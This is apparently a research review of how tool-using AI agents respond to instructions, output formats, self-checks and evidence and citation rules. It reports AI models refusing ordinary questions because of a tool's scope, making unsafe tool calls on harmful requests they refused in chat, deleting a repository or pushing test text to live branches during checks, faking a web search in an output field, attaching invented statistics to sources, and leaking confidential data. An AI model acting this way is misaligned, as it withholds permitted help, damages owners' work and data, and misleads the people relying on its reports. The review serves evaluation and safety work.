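Flash-Lite rarely used the tool, so unnecessary calls can't explain most of its loss. Without a tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. With the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat a tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. Llama, by contrast, called the useless tool in about three quarters of cases.

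The added instruction raised the average to 88.0%, but it also changed results on questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS called the tool for 72.4% of these questions, down from 94.4%, and its correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers also fell, from 95.4% to 86.8%, but it used the tool as often as before, so less frequent tool use can't explain the drop. Two models improved on these questions, Llama from 35.0% to 87.2% and Flash-Lite from 78.8% to 95.8%.

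The instruction would be risky for an agent that is supposed to look things up. It tells the model to "answer directly from your own knowledge" when the available tool is unsuitable, while the refund agent's evidence rule requires every fact to come from a tool result. An owner who wants to use both would have to specify which questions need a lookup. The results may also not hold for current models, since all six models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Each model answered each question only once per condition.

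### When an output format blocks tool calls

Owners often need an agent's final answer in a fixed format that another program can read, such as JSON, which arranges text into named fields. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that this requirement could stop an agent from using tools. They asked seven models to analyse a business inquiry and gave them tools for searching the web and a knowledge base. Every model called tools in every run when it could answer freely. When the researchers enforced a JSON format, the six open-weight models made no tool calls, while GPT-5.4-mini still made them in every run.

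The models had not disobeyed their instructions, because the required reply format prevented them from calling tools. Before choosing each token, the software running the model excludes any that would break the format. A reply must begin with an opening brace, but the Qwen models begin a tool call with an angle bracket. The software therefore gives the call's first token a probability of zero, which a rule in the prompt does not do.

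This explains why stronger instructions made no difference, even with a setting that is supposed to require a tool call. Further training on up to 6,000 examples didn't help either, because the software applies the mask after the model computes its probabilities.

The replies still had the correct format, which made the failure hard to notice. One model filled the field for the buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results", although it had not run a search. Some replies had the `need_search` field set to true, but no search took place.

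Li and colleagues solved the problem by running the model twice. In the first pass, the agent uses tools and can answer in any format. In the second, it has no tools and puts the results into JSON. Tool use rose from 0% to 100% of runs, and all the answers kept the required format, but this method needs an extra model call.

The evidence for what causes the problem is stronger than the evidence for how common it is. The comparison between models used one task, repeated five times per condition, although more than 200 other queries to one Qwen model gave the same result. The researchers traced the mask in one serving program with Qwen's format for tool calls, so the explanation is less certain for the other model families. Tools and a fixed format can work together if the software allows it, as they did with GPT-5.4-mini.

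### Choosing instructions or choosing tools

*Dynamic Harness Search* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether improving an agent's instructions or its tools would matter more. In its system, a small model designs an agent setup for each question. The model can add agents with different roles, give them instructions and grant them tools. The researchers then limited the model's choices on 500 questions from HotpotQA, the set of multi-passage questions used in the ReAct study.

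| Choices available | Correct (%) | Change (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents, instructions and tools | 69.4 | |
| Tools only | 67.9 | −1.5 (−3.1 to −0.1) |
| Instructions only | 60.3 | −9.1 (−12.0 to −6.4) |

The researchers think the tools-only version did well because the benchmark relies on retrieval. An agent can use a file reader to bring missing text into its context, but an instruction to read carefully doesn't help if the agent can't open the text.

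That reasoning may not explain this gap, though it is sound in general. Both restricted versions had a single agent in a coding role, and only four of the available instructions applied to it, none of which concerned finding evidence. The four were to think before generating code, write concise code, follow Excel's formula standards, and handle division by zero and empty datasets.

The same underlying model answered 67.9% of the full HotpotQA test set correctly with no tools or special setup. The tools-only version did no better on its 500 questions, so the tools may have added little, and the coding instructions or coding role may have lowered the other version's score. The result from Sagar and colleagues doesn't show that well-chosen instructions about evidence matter less than tools.

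### Do refusals in text carry over to tool calls?

A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this by presenting harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each once as ordinary chat and once with tools available. Software checked the arguments of each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or filling an approval field with "skip_approval".

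The table shows how often each model refused in chat, and how often it made an unsafe call for a request it had refused there. The last two columns compare a neutral system prompt with one that contained safety reminders.

| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call after chat refusal, all prompts (%) | Neutral prompt (%) | Safety reminders (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 63 | 39 |
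| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 25 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 13 | 25 | 3 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Safety reminders reduced unsafe calls in every model, in some cases by a lot, but every model still made some. Command R's low figures are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

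In four of the five models, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing was weaker when tools were present. Restoring it stopped 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma and 13% to 34% in the other four models, mostly because the models then made no call. When they still called a tool, at least 80% of the calls were unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The requests with tools named particular tools, while the chat versions did not, so the wording changed along with the tools. The models are also older open-weight ones, so the figures can't be applied to current commercial agents. The figures still show that a refusal in chat is weak evidence of what an agent will do, so an owner should test a prohibition by checking the agent's calls.

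### Permitted tools can still leak data

An agent can stay within its permitted tools and still do harm with them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The institutes gave three unnamed models 12 routine tasks, such as handling refunds, welcoming new employees and booking flights. The test involved no attacker, unlike prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times per model, with another model as judge.

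Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, task set and institute. Many of the others failed on correctness without leaking anything. The share that met every applicable safety criterion was higher, from 36.5% to 100%. Results also depended on the test environment. On the same six tasks, one model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but 35.0% of Korea's.

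An agent could complete a task correctly and still handle its data unsafely. In one task, the agent had to copy build settings from a private code repository to a public template and leave out passwords and keys. Two models met all the correctness criteria, but no model met all the safety criteria in more than 10% of its runs.

Baek and colleagues looked for agents using tools or records outside the task, but many of the leaks they tested for involve a tool the agent needs. In one task, the agent schedules a meeting with an outside company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The meeting notes also mention that the agent's own firm may sue that company. The task requires the email tool, and both the tool and the recipients are permitted, so the limit has to apply to the text of the message. Software could block attachments to outside addresses or text that looks like a password,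 but a simple check wouldn't recognize a paraphrase of the firm's legal plans.

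## Do written self-checking steps catch errors?

Telling agents to check their work adds less than one might expect, because they usually check it anyway. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* that ten agents ran some check on 99.5% of their complete solutions, although the standard prompt did not ask for one. The checks exposed only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only about half of the solutions that the checks exposed.

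### Checking, detection and repair

Luo and colleagues ran each agent three times on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Three judge models read the trace of each run, identified when the agent first had a complete solution, and classified the first round of checks after that point. Software then replayed the trace up to that point and ran the official grader to determine whether the solution was already correct before the agent checked it.

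| Stage | What it measures | Average (%) | Range across agents (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking | Complete solutions that the agent checks | 99.5 | 98.1–100 |
| Detection | Wrong solutions for which the check's output shows an error | 61.4 | 48.9–71.5 |
| Repair | Exposed errors after which the final solution is right | 49.4 | 23.7–75.7 |

In one run, GLM-5.2 had to finish a proof in Coq, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Its first complete proof was wrong. The agent compiled the file, got an error message for line 13, changed that step, and recompiled it without errors. This run succeeded at all three stages.

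Most runs that start with a wrong solution don't. Suppose an average agent attempts 100 tasks. Its first complete solution is right on 32 and wrong on 68. It checks practically all of the 68, the checks expose 42, and it repairs 21. A wrong solution's chance of repair is

$$0.995 \times 0.614 \times 0.494 \approx 0.30.$$

The agent finishes with 53 right answers and 47 wrong ones. The check revealed no error in 26 of the wrong answers, and in the other 21 it revealed an error that the agent failed to fix. The measured average was somewhat higher, at 57.3% right, probably in part because agents found some errors after the first round of checks. The estimate of 53 is also approximate because it comes from multiplying averages from ten different agents.

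The example shows why telling an agent to check its work achieves little. Checking every time would rescue about 0.1% of tasks. Perfect detection would rescue about 13% if the newly detected errors were as easy to repair as the others, and perfect repair would rescue about 21%.

A clean check is weak evidence that a solution is right. The average agent gets a clean result on about 29 of its 32 right solutions, but also on most of its 26 undetected wrong ones. Luo and colleagues found that only 51.5% of solutions with a clean result were right. When a check did show an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time.

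Stronger agents were better at repairing errors but not at detecting them. GPT-5.5 repaired 75.5% of exposed errors, while Qwen3.5-9B repaired only 23.7%. However, GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.6% of its wrong solutions, compared with 69.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, probably because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtler.

These definitions favor the agents. Running a new program for the first time counts as a check, so the 99.5% includes ordinary development. An error counts as detected if it appears in the output, even if the agent overlooks it. The repair figure therefore includes agents that ignored errors their checks had revealed, as some did in HANDBOOK.md.

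### Four places to put a check

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent. They used seven models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with three runs per task. The designs fall into four groups:

1. **An initial instruction** tells the agent "don't just re-read your work - actually run it", read the output and fix what is wrong.
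2. **Reminders** repeat this during the work, after an edit or every few turns, up to four times.
3. **A completion gate** sends one message when the agent tries to finish. Depending on the design, it asks the agent to reread its changes, asks it to run them, or tells it that the task is not complete.
4. **A separate critic**, the cheaper model Qwen3.7-Plus, starts with a fresh context. It lists the task's requirements, tests the work in the same environment without changing it, and returns any defects to the agent for repair.

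The table gives the average change in success across the seven models, and the cost as a multiple of the cost with no added check. A dash marks a cost that the paper shows only in a plot.

| Design | Terminal-Bench (points) | SWE-bench (points) | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Same instruction in the user's message | +1.2 | −1.1 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
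| Reminders (three designs) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Gate: reread the changes | +0.7 | +0.5 | — | — |
| Gate: run and check (two designs) | +2.6 to +4.5 | −0.5 to +1.5 | — | — |
| Gate: recheck by running, when the agent finishes | +4.1 | −0.3 | — | — |
| Gate: recheck by running, no later than 80% of the time limit | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Gate: reject the work (three designs) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
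| Separate critic (four designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

The reminders clearly made agents check their work more often. Without them, agents ran a recognizable check before editing again or stopping in only 6% to 14% of editing turns. When a reminder followed an edit, they ran one within two turns in 58% to 72% of cases. The two measures are defined slightly differently, but the increase in checking is large, while the gain in success is small. This fits the finding that failures to detect and repair errors hurt agents' success more than failures to check.

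Rejecting the agent's answer worked better than politely asking it to reread its work, but took more steps. To reject an answer, the harness sent the agent a message saying that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had been run. Agents then typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to reread. They changed files in 86% to 96% of the runs with a rejection, whether or not the work had been wrong.

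A single critic gave the most improvement for its cost. Additional reviews helped a little more, raising success on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% with one critic to 65.8% with four critics and 66.1% with four successive rounds. Four critics cost less than four rounds ($0.62 versus $0.77 per run) because the agent revised its work only once, after receiving all four reviews.

It's unclear how much of the critic's advantage comes from its independence. The critic was also a different model from the agent and had far longer, more demanding instructions. Zhang and colleagues did not test a critic that was the same model as the agent, with a fresh context and the short instruction.

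### Results by model and type of task

Zhang and colleagues also built VisualBench, 18 tasks that ask for something to look at or use, such as a playable game or an interactive chart. Human raters blindly compared versions made with and without the added check. The score is net preference, the percentage of comparisons the checked version won minus the percentage it lost.

Each cell in the next table gives the change on Terminal-Bench, then SWE-bench, then VisualBench. For instructions, reminders and gates, the table shows the only design of each that they tested on all three sets. The reminder was a user message sent after each edit, and the gate was the early request to recheck. They tested two critics on all three sets, and the table shows the one that received the task and the agent's changes. The other also received the agent's full trace, and its averages were +8.4, +6.1 and +13.2.

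| Model | System instruction | Reminder | Early recheck | Critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.7-Max | +7.1 / +1.1 / +2.8 | +14.3 / −4.6 / −12.5 | +9.5 / −4.6 / −4.3 | +10.7 / −1.1 / +8.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +8.0 / −2.3 / −1.4 | +13.3 / 0.0 / +2.8 | +13.3 / +2.3 / +4.3 | +6.7 / +5.7 / +82.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | +6.0 / +6.9 / −8.3 | +4.8 / +1.1 / −12.5 | +3.6 / +1.1 / +9.4 | +3.6 / +5.7 / +11.5 |
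| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.0 / +2.3 / −10.0 | +3.6 / −2.3 / −11.8 | +9.5 / +5.7 / +8.9 | 0.0 / +6.9 / +12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +4.8 / +4.6 / +5.6 | +4.8 / −1.1 / −5.6 | +6.0 / +10.3 / −8.0 | 0.0 / −3.4 / +12.5 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −2.4 / +2.3 / −8.3 | +1.2 / −1.1 / +4.2 | −7.1 / +5.7 / +1.5 | +8.3 / +13.8 / +7.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.0 / +12.6 / −2.8 | −3.6 / +5.7 / +12.5 | 0.0 / +8.0 / +5.7 | +11.9 / +8.0 / +12.9 |
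| All models | +3.3 / +3.9 / −3.2 | +5.4 / −0.3 / −3.2 | +4.8 / +4.1 / +2.7 | +5.9 / +5.1 / +21.2 |

Single entries are unreliable, since one extra successful run adds about 1.2 points on the coding tasks. A model's results are also not independent, because every design is compared with the same unassisted runs. MiniMax-M2.5 improved on SWE-bench under all 17 designs, and Qwen3.7-Max did the same on Terminal-Bench, but some of that improvement could be due to bad luck in the unassisted runs.

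On visual tasks, the initial instruction and the reminder lowered the average slightly, while the critic in the table helped all seven models. The critic's average gain was 21.2 points, but this was raised by Qwen3.8-Max, which gained 82.8. The other six models gained about 11 on average.

Checking can also damage finished work. One task required a Git server that publishes a website whenever someone uploads changes. Qwen3.7-Max, when instructed to check its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test. It lost the script that published the site and failed the task despite rebuilding it. On the same task, Kimi-K2.7-Code uploaded test text to the live branches after a completion gate and left it there. Both models passed the task without the added check.

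### Checks that an automated search kept and rejected

In *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026), software decides where checks belong. A language model reads traces of failed runs and proposes changes to an existing harness, which could include adding a check at any point in a run. Vestrum keeps a group of changes only if results on a few development tasks meet set criteria.

Three of the four tests concern memory. AMA-Bench has questions about long records of tool use, LoCoMo has questions about long conversations, and in UltraHorizon an agent must work out an environment's hidden rules. The fourth is a hard version of Terminal-Bench.

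| Test | Check | Result in development | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMA-Bench | Compare each note with its source when saving it | Repaired 17 of the 18 notes examined | Yes |
| AMA-Bench | Recheck every final answer against the raw records | Rewrote 82 of 120 answers; fixed 5, broke 9 | No |
| AMA-Bench | Recheck only answers about counts and states | Changed 12; fixed 6, broke 4 | No |
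| LoCoMo | Check claims against retrieved text when merging partial answers | 79.6% correct, against at most 77.0% for two alternatives | Yes |
| LoCoMo | Audit every final answer | Changed 22; improved 2, worsened 6 | No |
| UltraHorizon | Replay recorded observations before committing to a rule | Score of 33.3 against 26.7, together with other changes | Yes |
| UltraHorizon | Require enough varied observations before committing | Blocked every run; 26.7 against 36.7 | No |
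| Terminal-Bench | Require a stated invariant and a test script before the first edit | Had nothing to block | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench | Have a separate model review the finished work | Found real bugs but gained no hidden tests | No |

According to the development notes on AMA-Bench, the audit failed because "always-verify second-guesses correct answers". The LoCoMo audit had a similar problem. In three of the six answers it made worse, the auditor replaced a correct answer with a statement that the answer could not be confirmed.

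Parashar and colleagues emphasize that every check the search kept acts early, before the agent commits to a result. Early timing isn't enough by itself. In UltraHorizon, the check that blocked every run acted at the same point as the one the search kept, but the one it kept also used recorded observations that could contradict the proposed rule.

The checks did help on new tasks. On one group of UltraHorizon tasks, the original harness scored 56.5, the modified harness 70.8, and the modified harness without the check 64.1. On LoCoMo, the corresponding scores were 71.5%, 75.1% and 73.2%. In both cases, the checks accounted for about half of the improvement.

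The evidence against final audits is less conclusive. On LoCoMo, a version with two audits scored 82.2% overall, against 80.3% for the version the search kept, though the two versions also differed in other ways. The Terminal-Bench rejections also seem to conflict with the success of the critic tested by Zhang and colleagues, but Vestrum judged each proposal on a few difficult tasks, where an average gain of six to nine points would be easy to miss. The AMA-Bench auditor also rewrote answers itself, whereas the critic returned a defect that the agent could reproduce before changing anything.

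### Self-correction without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse after they reviewed them.

Agents can now get outside feedback by running programs and opening files, but newer models can also correct some reasoning without it. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Discover and Prove*. GPT-OSS-120B solved a problem in ordinary language, searched its own solution for errors, and revised it, with up to 30 attempts. A second model then used the answer to write a formal proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. The table shows results without and with explicit self-checking.

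| Problem set | Correct answers | Completed proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PutnamBench | 265 → 293 of 340 | 32 → 36 of 660 |
| FIMO-Hard | 38 → 43 of 70 | 3 → 3 of 149 |
| CombiBench | 29 → 32 of 45 | 10 → 9 of 100 |
| MiniF2F-Hard | 197 → 197 of 197 | 204 → 201 of 244 |

Self-checking raised answer accuracy from 78% to 86% on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a difficult university competition. It could not raise accuracy on MiniF2F-Hard, where the model already answered everything correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that on easier sets, self-checking makes the model question itself too much and adds noise. That doesn't explain the loss of one to three proofs well, because the number of correct answers didn't fall on any set. Chance in the proof-writing stage could account for a loss that small.

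The repeated attempts also used more computation, which may explain part of the gain. The researchers did not compare them with spending the same amount of computation on independent solutions and a vote.

Since 2023, some models have also been trained to check their own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to judge their own solutions improved their ability to find and correct errors while reasoning. Luo and colleagues trained three smaller models for the same purpose. Each small model wrote a complete solution, and then a stronger model took over to check and repair it. The small model trained only on the stronger model's part. The three models' success rates on Terminal-Bench rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points, compared with 1.1 to 8.6 when they trained on the stronger model's complete runs.

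The stronger model received a written instruction to check and repair the work, but the researchers deleted that instruction from the training examples. The small models therefore improved without the instruction in their prompts.

### Does a check need new information?

The differences in the closest direct test are too small and inconsistent to support a common explanation for these mixed results, which is that a check helps when it brings in new information, such as test output, and does little when the model only rereads its work. The test compares two of the completion gates, which sent their messages at the same moment and in the same form. Asking the model to run its work raised the score by 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and lowered it by 0.5 on SWE-bench. Asking it to reread its work raised the scores by 0.7 and 0.5 points, respectively.

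The comparison is confounded because an agent told to reread could still run its program, and most agents had probably run something already. An agent learns nothing new by repeating a test that passed. It is more useful to ask whether the check could have exposed the particular mistake.

One Terminal-Bench task required a pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. MiniMax-M2.5 assumed the date always follows the address. It passed all 39 of its own tests but failed the task, because none of them checked that assumption. In another run, the critic tried a line with the date first and reported that it didn't match, and the agent corrected the pattern.

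Agents often build their own assumptions into their tests. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check solutions to 222 tasks. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. For a banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations that omitted a harmless lookup. Its trial solution omitted the lookup too, so the trial could not reveal the mistake, and the finished program rejected all nine valid solutions.

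A flawed test can still be useful. In *REAgent* (2026), tests that a model wrote for software bugs were fully correct 13% of the time with a simple prompt and 23% to 46% with the paper's method. The system fixed more bugs with these tests than without them.

New information doesn't guarantee that a check will help, and a check can sometimes help without it. The AMA-Bench auditor consulted the raw records but still made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers right. GPT-OSS-120B improved its answers to hard mathematics problems after rereading only its own reasoning. The wording of the check also matters. In *When to Rethink* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, changing only the checking prompt clearly changed the results.

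The explanation works better as advice for tasks where the agent can look facts up. Line 8 of the refund rules adds no new information, so following it didn't lead the agent to open the charge records. Requiring the agent to open them at line 8 would reveal a mistaken refund only after the money had gone out, so the check belongs before the call to `refund_charge`.

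## Does an instruction to use only retrieved evidence ground an agent's answers?

An instruction to answer only from retrieved evidence changes what agents do, but it seldom grounds their answers in that evidence. In the most direct test, at most 4.1% of any model's answers were both correct and grounded, even under a strict version of the rule. An instruction that named the file to answer from worked much better in a study of simulation results.

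### A direct test on code repositories

Elkoussy and Perez applied their item-by-item grounding test to 160 questions about 16 Python repositories. Each question asked which file defines a particular function or class. The agents could list a folder's contents or read a file. Three models answered every question twice under each of two prompts.

The default prompt already told the agent to read the source code and "not rely on memory". The strict prompt allowed only facts from files that the agent had opened during the task. The agent could name only files, classes and functions it had seen there, and if it couldn't find the answer, it had to say it didn't know. The experiment therefore compares a strict evidence rule with a mild one, and can't show what either adds to a prompt with no such rule.

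Each cell gives the share of runs with the default prompt, then with the strict one.

| Model | Correct, grounded (%) | Correct, ungrounded (%) | Incorrect, grounded (%) | Incorrect, ungrounded (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 → 4.1 | 7.5 → 3.8 | 48.4 → 50.6 | 40.6 → 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0 → 0.3 | 49.7 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 3.4 | 50.3 → 36.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 → 3.4 | 48.8 → 44.7 | 1.6 → 9.7 | 49.7 → 42.2 |

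Each model was run about 320 times with each prompt, so Qwen3.5-397B's rise from 0.0% to 0.3% in correct, grounded answers comes from one run. Gemma's rise to 3.4% comes from 11 runs, and Qwen3.5-9B's rise comes from two.

For the two larger models, most of the added grounding came from refusals, which pass the test automatically. Under the strict prompt, refusals made up 91.7% of the grounded runs for Qwen3.5-397B, 71.4% for Gemma and 16.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. Refusing is better than guessing when the agent hasn't found the function, but every question had an answer in the repository.

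The strict prompt led Qwen3.5-397B to open an average of seven more files per run, and its share of correct answers rose by 10 points. Gemma opened only 0.36 more files per run and was correct about as often as before. Oddly, Qwen3.5-397B gave only one more correct answer that passed the grounding test. The test itself may be part of the reason.

### Does the test recognize a supported answer?

In this experiment, an answer passes the test only if every item in it is a file the agent opened or a name defined in the text the agent read.

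Matching this strict can reject an answer that the evidence supports. An agent might open the right file and report the function correctly, but also mention a neighbouring file that it saw only in a folder listing, or a function that the opened file calls but doesn't define. The researchers asked for thorough answers that cite specific files, classes and functions, which gives a careful answer more chances to fail. One answer by Qwen3.5-397B contained 76 items, of which 53 matched. That answer was also wrong, but a correct answer of the same length would have had the same risk of being rejected.

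The test can also accept an unsupported answer. An agent passes if it opens the wrong file and names that file as its answer, because the path matches. Many of Qwen3.5-9B's incorrect answers that were counted as grounded arose this way.

To check the test, Elkoussy and Perez had another model read each trace and judge whether it supported every claim in the answer. The judge and the test agreed on 77.6% of runs. That sounds high, but the judge accepted only 6.4% of answers and the test only 20.9%, so they would often agree by rejecting the same answer by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

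$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.776 - 0.754}{1 - 0.754} \approx 0.09,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

A kappa of 0.09 means that passing the test barely predicts whether the judge would find support. It doesn't show which of the two is wrong, and kappa is often low when nearly all cases fall into one category. Given the percentages that Elkoussy and Perez report, an agreement of 77.6% is possible only if both methods accepted the same 2.5% or so of answers, so more than half of the answers that the judge accepted had failed the test. This rules out their conclusion that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer.

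Strict matching still can't explain most of the result. Under the default prompt, the model Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly half the time, but the judge accepted only about 2% of its answers. The judge accepted at most 9% under the strict prompt. Two quite different methods therefore found little support for this model's answers.

The correct but ungrounded answers might come from memory of well-known code. The paper tests this by comparing popular and obscure repositories, but its main text and appendix report opposite trends, so the comparison doesn't show whether memory was the source. Many runs have a simpler explanation, which is that the agent looked at the folder listing and named a likely file without opening it. For example, `api.py` is a reasonable guess for where a library defines its `request` function, but the filename doesn't show that the function is there.

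### Answering without opening the source

Agents that search documents often stop early. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) studied an agent whose search tool returns five short snippets and whose read tool opens the full passage behind a snippet. They ran GPT-5-mini, at its minimal reasoning setting, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, where answering a question requires several linked facts. The original prompt let the agent answer from a snippet in some cases. A stricter version forbade any answer before a successful read.

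| Question set | Answered without reading, original → strict (%) | Correct, original → strict (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 21.8 → 12.4 | 79.6 → 79.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.4 → 20.7 | 64.4 → 61.6 |
| MuSiQue | 65.5 → 48.1 | 34.2 → 37.4 |

The rule concerned a single, easily recognized action, but the agent still broke it on nearly half of the MuSiQue questions. Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall. Across the agents without a software check, 58.5% of the wrong answers given without reading named something that did not appear in the snippets.

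Extra reasoning didn't reliably lead to more reading. GPT-5-mini skipped the evidence less often at medium reasoning effort. But when Roh and Han allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,024 tokens of hidden reasoning, it answered without reading more often on all three sets, by 42.6 points on MuSiQue. In one case, Gemini read a passage and correctly named a virus's genus with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it searched once, read nothing and restated the symptoms from the question.

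These are small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may follow such a rule more closely. Reading passages also doesn't guarantee a grounded answer. Of the wrong answers that Roh and Han attributed to poor evidence gathering, 43.2% came from agents that had read at least one passage, but not enough to cover what the question or answer needed.

### What a citation shows

Many evidence rules require citations, which let a reader check an answer without seeing the trace. A citation grounds a claim only if the cited page supports the claim, not if the page merely exists or is on the right topic.

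Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured all three levels for 14 models that searched the web and wrote cited reports on 130 research questions. The system prompt required a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Link works (%) | On topic (%) | Supports the claim (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
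| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

GPT-5.4's links all worked and it had nearly the best score for relevance, but fewer than half of its citations supported their claims. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the sentence citing it.

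The scoring method probably makes support look somewhat worse than it is. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software attached it to every preceding sentence that had no citation of its own. The model judge could then fail the citation for not supporting a sentence it was never meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

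Rules that demand more research could make citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, but they did not test this. Longer research may instead lead to more ambitious claims. They don't report the number of citations at each limit, so the figures for two calls could be based on very few.

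How much of each source the model sees also matters. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that showing a small model more of each retrieved page raised the share of cited claims that were supported from 0.45 to 0.58. Even when the researchers supplied the correct sources, the share was only 0.37 with less text, compared with 0.58 with more.

Citations that support a claim can still mislead if they all repeat one original source. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed a check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several pages that traced to the same origin, such as copies of one news story. These answers would satisfy a rule that requires two citations per claim, although the second citation adds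 no independent evidence.

### Where miscited sentences come from

Deep-research systems, which search the web and write long cited reports, usually divide the work among several agents. Searchers retrieve pages and shorten them, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Each step can introduce an error in a claim or its citation.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors in three open-source systems. They took a sentence from an agent's output and had a model look for supporting passages in that agent's own input. Depending on what it found, they classified the sentence as correct or as one of four kinds of error:

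- **Hallucination:** the input does not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the input supports it, but only with material that has no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input has citations, but the agent left them out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

Human annotators agreed with the method's exact verdict on 76% of 50 sentences. The table shows the percentage of sampled outputs with an error.

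| Part of the system | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8 | 6.4 | — |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter, which drafts chapters | — | 61.6 | — |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents made the fewest errors when they worked from one document at a time. AI-Q's summaries, which combine all the documents from a search, had errors in 62.0% of sampled sentences, while MS-Agent's summaries of single documents had almost none. The systems use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap.

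In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors that reached the final report were traced to the orchestrator, although the researcher made errors more than twice as often. Many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. The tracing method also starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds, so when both agents mishandled the same claim, it attributes the error to the orchestrator.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the others were missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a smaller model throughout, hallucinations made up 95% of the errors. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. An agent can also repeat a claim that an earlier agent invented. SLEUTH's sourced notes would not prevent this.

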